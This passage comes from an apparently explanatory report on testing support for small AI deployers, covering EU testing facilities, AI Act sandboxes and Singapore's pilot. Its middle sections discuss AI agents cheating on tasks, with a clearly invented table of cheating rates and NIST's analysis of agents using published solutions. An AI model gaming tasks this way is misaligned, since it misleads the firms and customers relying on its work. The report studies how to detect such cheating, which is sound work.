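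Small and medium-sized firms pay a reduced price or nothing. Charité's *Concept of Testing and Experimentation Facilities*, which reproduces the Commission's answers to common questions, explains that every site has a price list, that large companies pay the listed price, and that discounts for smaller ones count as state aid. In *TEF Health Call 2026* (2026), for example, the French health data agency Health Data Hub offers small firms free help designing and carrying out validation studies. Free services last only as long as the funded projects, so the facilities will later need other income and may come to depend on their customers' fees.

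These discounts mainly help developers. The facilities take products that have worked in a laboratory but are not yet ready for sale. LNE, the testing body that coordinates France's part in three of the networks, requires applicants for the subsidy to be privately owned, profit-making organisations with a prototype of an AI system, a robot or a drone. A small farm that had bought a finished weeding robot would not qualify, nor would a volunteer group like CheckMate.

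Deployers can still benefit indirectly. The Commission wants users such as farmers to help choose the test conditions, which could make products more reliable before anyone buys them. It also calls the facilities a shared toolbox for any user of AI, but it leaves most direct help for users to a separate network, the European Digital Innovation Hubs. The hubs let an organisation try a technology in its own surroundings before buying it. A trial could show that a product doesn't suit the site, but it would not detect a fault that appeared a year later.

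CEPIS's *DIGITAL Shows Strong Results In Driving Europe’s Digital Transformation*, which summarises an official evaluation, reports that 169 hubs have supported more than 90,000 companies and other organisations. The figure covers all kinds of digital technology, so it does not show how many organisations tested an AI system. CEPIS also reports that the testing facilities have been set up, but this does not show that many firms use them or that the tests find faults. Better evidence may be easy to collect, because at the health care facility both sides fill in an evaluation form after every service. The facilities could publish how many products they tested, how many had serious faults, and how many of those the developers repaired.

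### What the AI Act offers small deployers

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, provides small deployers with more help in the form of information than testing. As adopted in 2024, it requires member states to organise training for small firms and deployers and to answer their questions about the law. It also gives small firms priority access to regulatory sandboxes, normally for free. The Commission says the testing facilities can support these sandboxes.

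But the sandboxes are mainly for developers who want to test a system before putting it on the market. A deployer can take part as a developer's partner, which would suit a firm helping to design a new product but not a shop that wanted to check a chatbot it had used for a year. The 2024 text also requires deployers of high-risk systems to monitor them according to the developer's instructions, but it does not provide a shared set of test cases that a small deployer could use to do this.

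In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems and extending some of the relief for small firms to somewhat larger ones. These changes would make it easier to comply with the law, but they would not provide deployers with tests of their own installations.

### What a public table of cheating models would show

Published product tests, such as AusClinBench, cost a small firm nothing and require no application. Imagine that a testing company put five AI models through the same 25 scenarios, counted how often each cheated on its tasks, and published the results. With invented figures, the table might look like this:

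| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| Model A | 1% |
| Model B | 4% |
| Model C | 8% |
| Model D | 50% |
| Model E | 60% |

Suppose a small travel agency wants an AI agent to change bookings and issue refunds. It could ask the supplier which model the product uses, then check this table to avoid a model that cheats in half of its runs. The agency's staff might not notice if the supplier later switched from model C to model E to save money, so the contract should require the supplier to announce such changes.

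The average may hide the result that matters most to the agency. If all 25 scenarios had the same number of runs, model A could average 1% by cheating in 25% of the runs in one scenario and never in the others. An agency whose work resembled that scenario would have a serious problem even though it had chosen the best model in the table. Results for each scenario would help if the agency could tell which scenarios resembled its own tasks.

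The definition of cheating also matters. NIST, the American standards agency, has analysed cheating in records of earlier agent tests. It includes cases where an agent solves a task with information that would not be available in the real situation, such as a published solution. That spoils a test, but an AI travel agent that finds a correct answer online may be doing its job. NIST also warns that its figures cover only what its tool detected and are not absolute rates. People confirmed each reported case, but the tool may have missed others.

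The agency also cannot tell from the table how the model will behave in its own installation. Resaro, one of the testers in Singapore's pilot, found that the same model could pass or fail tests for false statements in different systems, depending on the instructions and context. The agency's agent might have an unclear refund policy or permission to change every customer's booking. Permissions also affect the amount of harm, because an agent that can only draft a refund for a person to approve does less damage when it cheats.

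The agency could run some invented bookings through its own system and read the record of the agent's actions. If the agent cheated in 8% of such tasks, a trial of 50 would have a 98% chance of including at least one case. At 1%, the chance would be only 39%. A small trial can therefore reveal frequent cheating but cannot confirm that cheating is very rare. Staff would also have to recognise the cheating, which is difficult if the final booking looks correct.

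### Repeated tests and comparisons between sites

Unlike EQA, none of these schemes both repeats its tests and compares deployers. Singapore's sandbox publishes separate case studies, but the tests use different data and their results are confidential. Changi General Hospital has taken part twice, but the second time it entered a different application, a chatbot that answers junior doctors' questions, and a different company did the testing. The two tests therefore cannot show whether the hospital's first application improved.

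The EU's facilities make a separate contract with each customer. A developer could return with a new version of its product, but the facilities do not send regular test rounds to the farms, factories or hospitals that use the finished product. A public table like the invented one would come closer to common test material, since every model would be tested on the same scenarios, but it would compare products rather than the sites that use them.

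Singapore could probably start comparing sites most easily with customer service chatbots, because its testers have already examined several. If fifty shops joined, the organiser could send each the same questions every six months, such as whether a customer can return an opened item after three weeks. Because the shops have different policies, each would supply its own correct answers before the round, and the organiser would check a sample against the published policies. The shops could then compare their error rates, and the organiser could see whether outdated answers came from a shared product or from one shop's own settings or documents.
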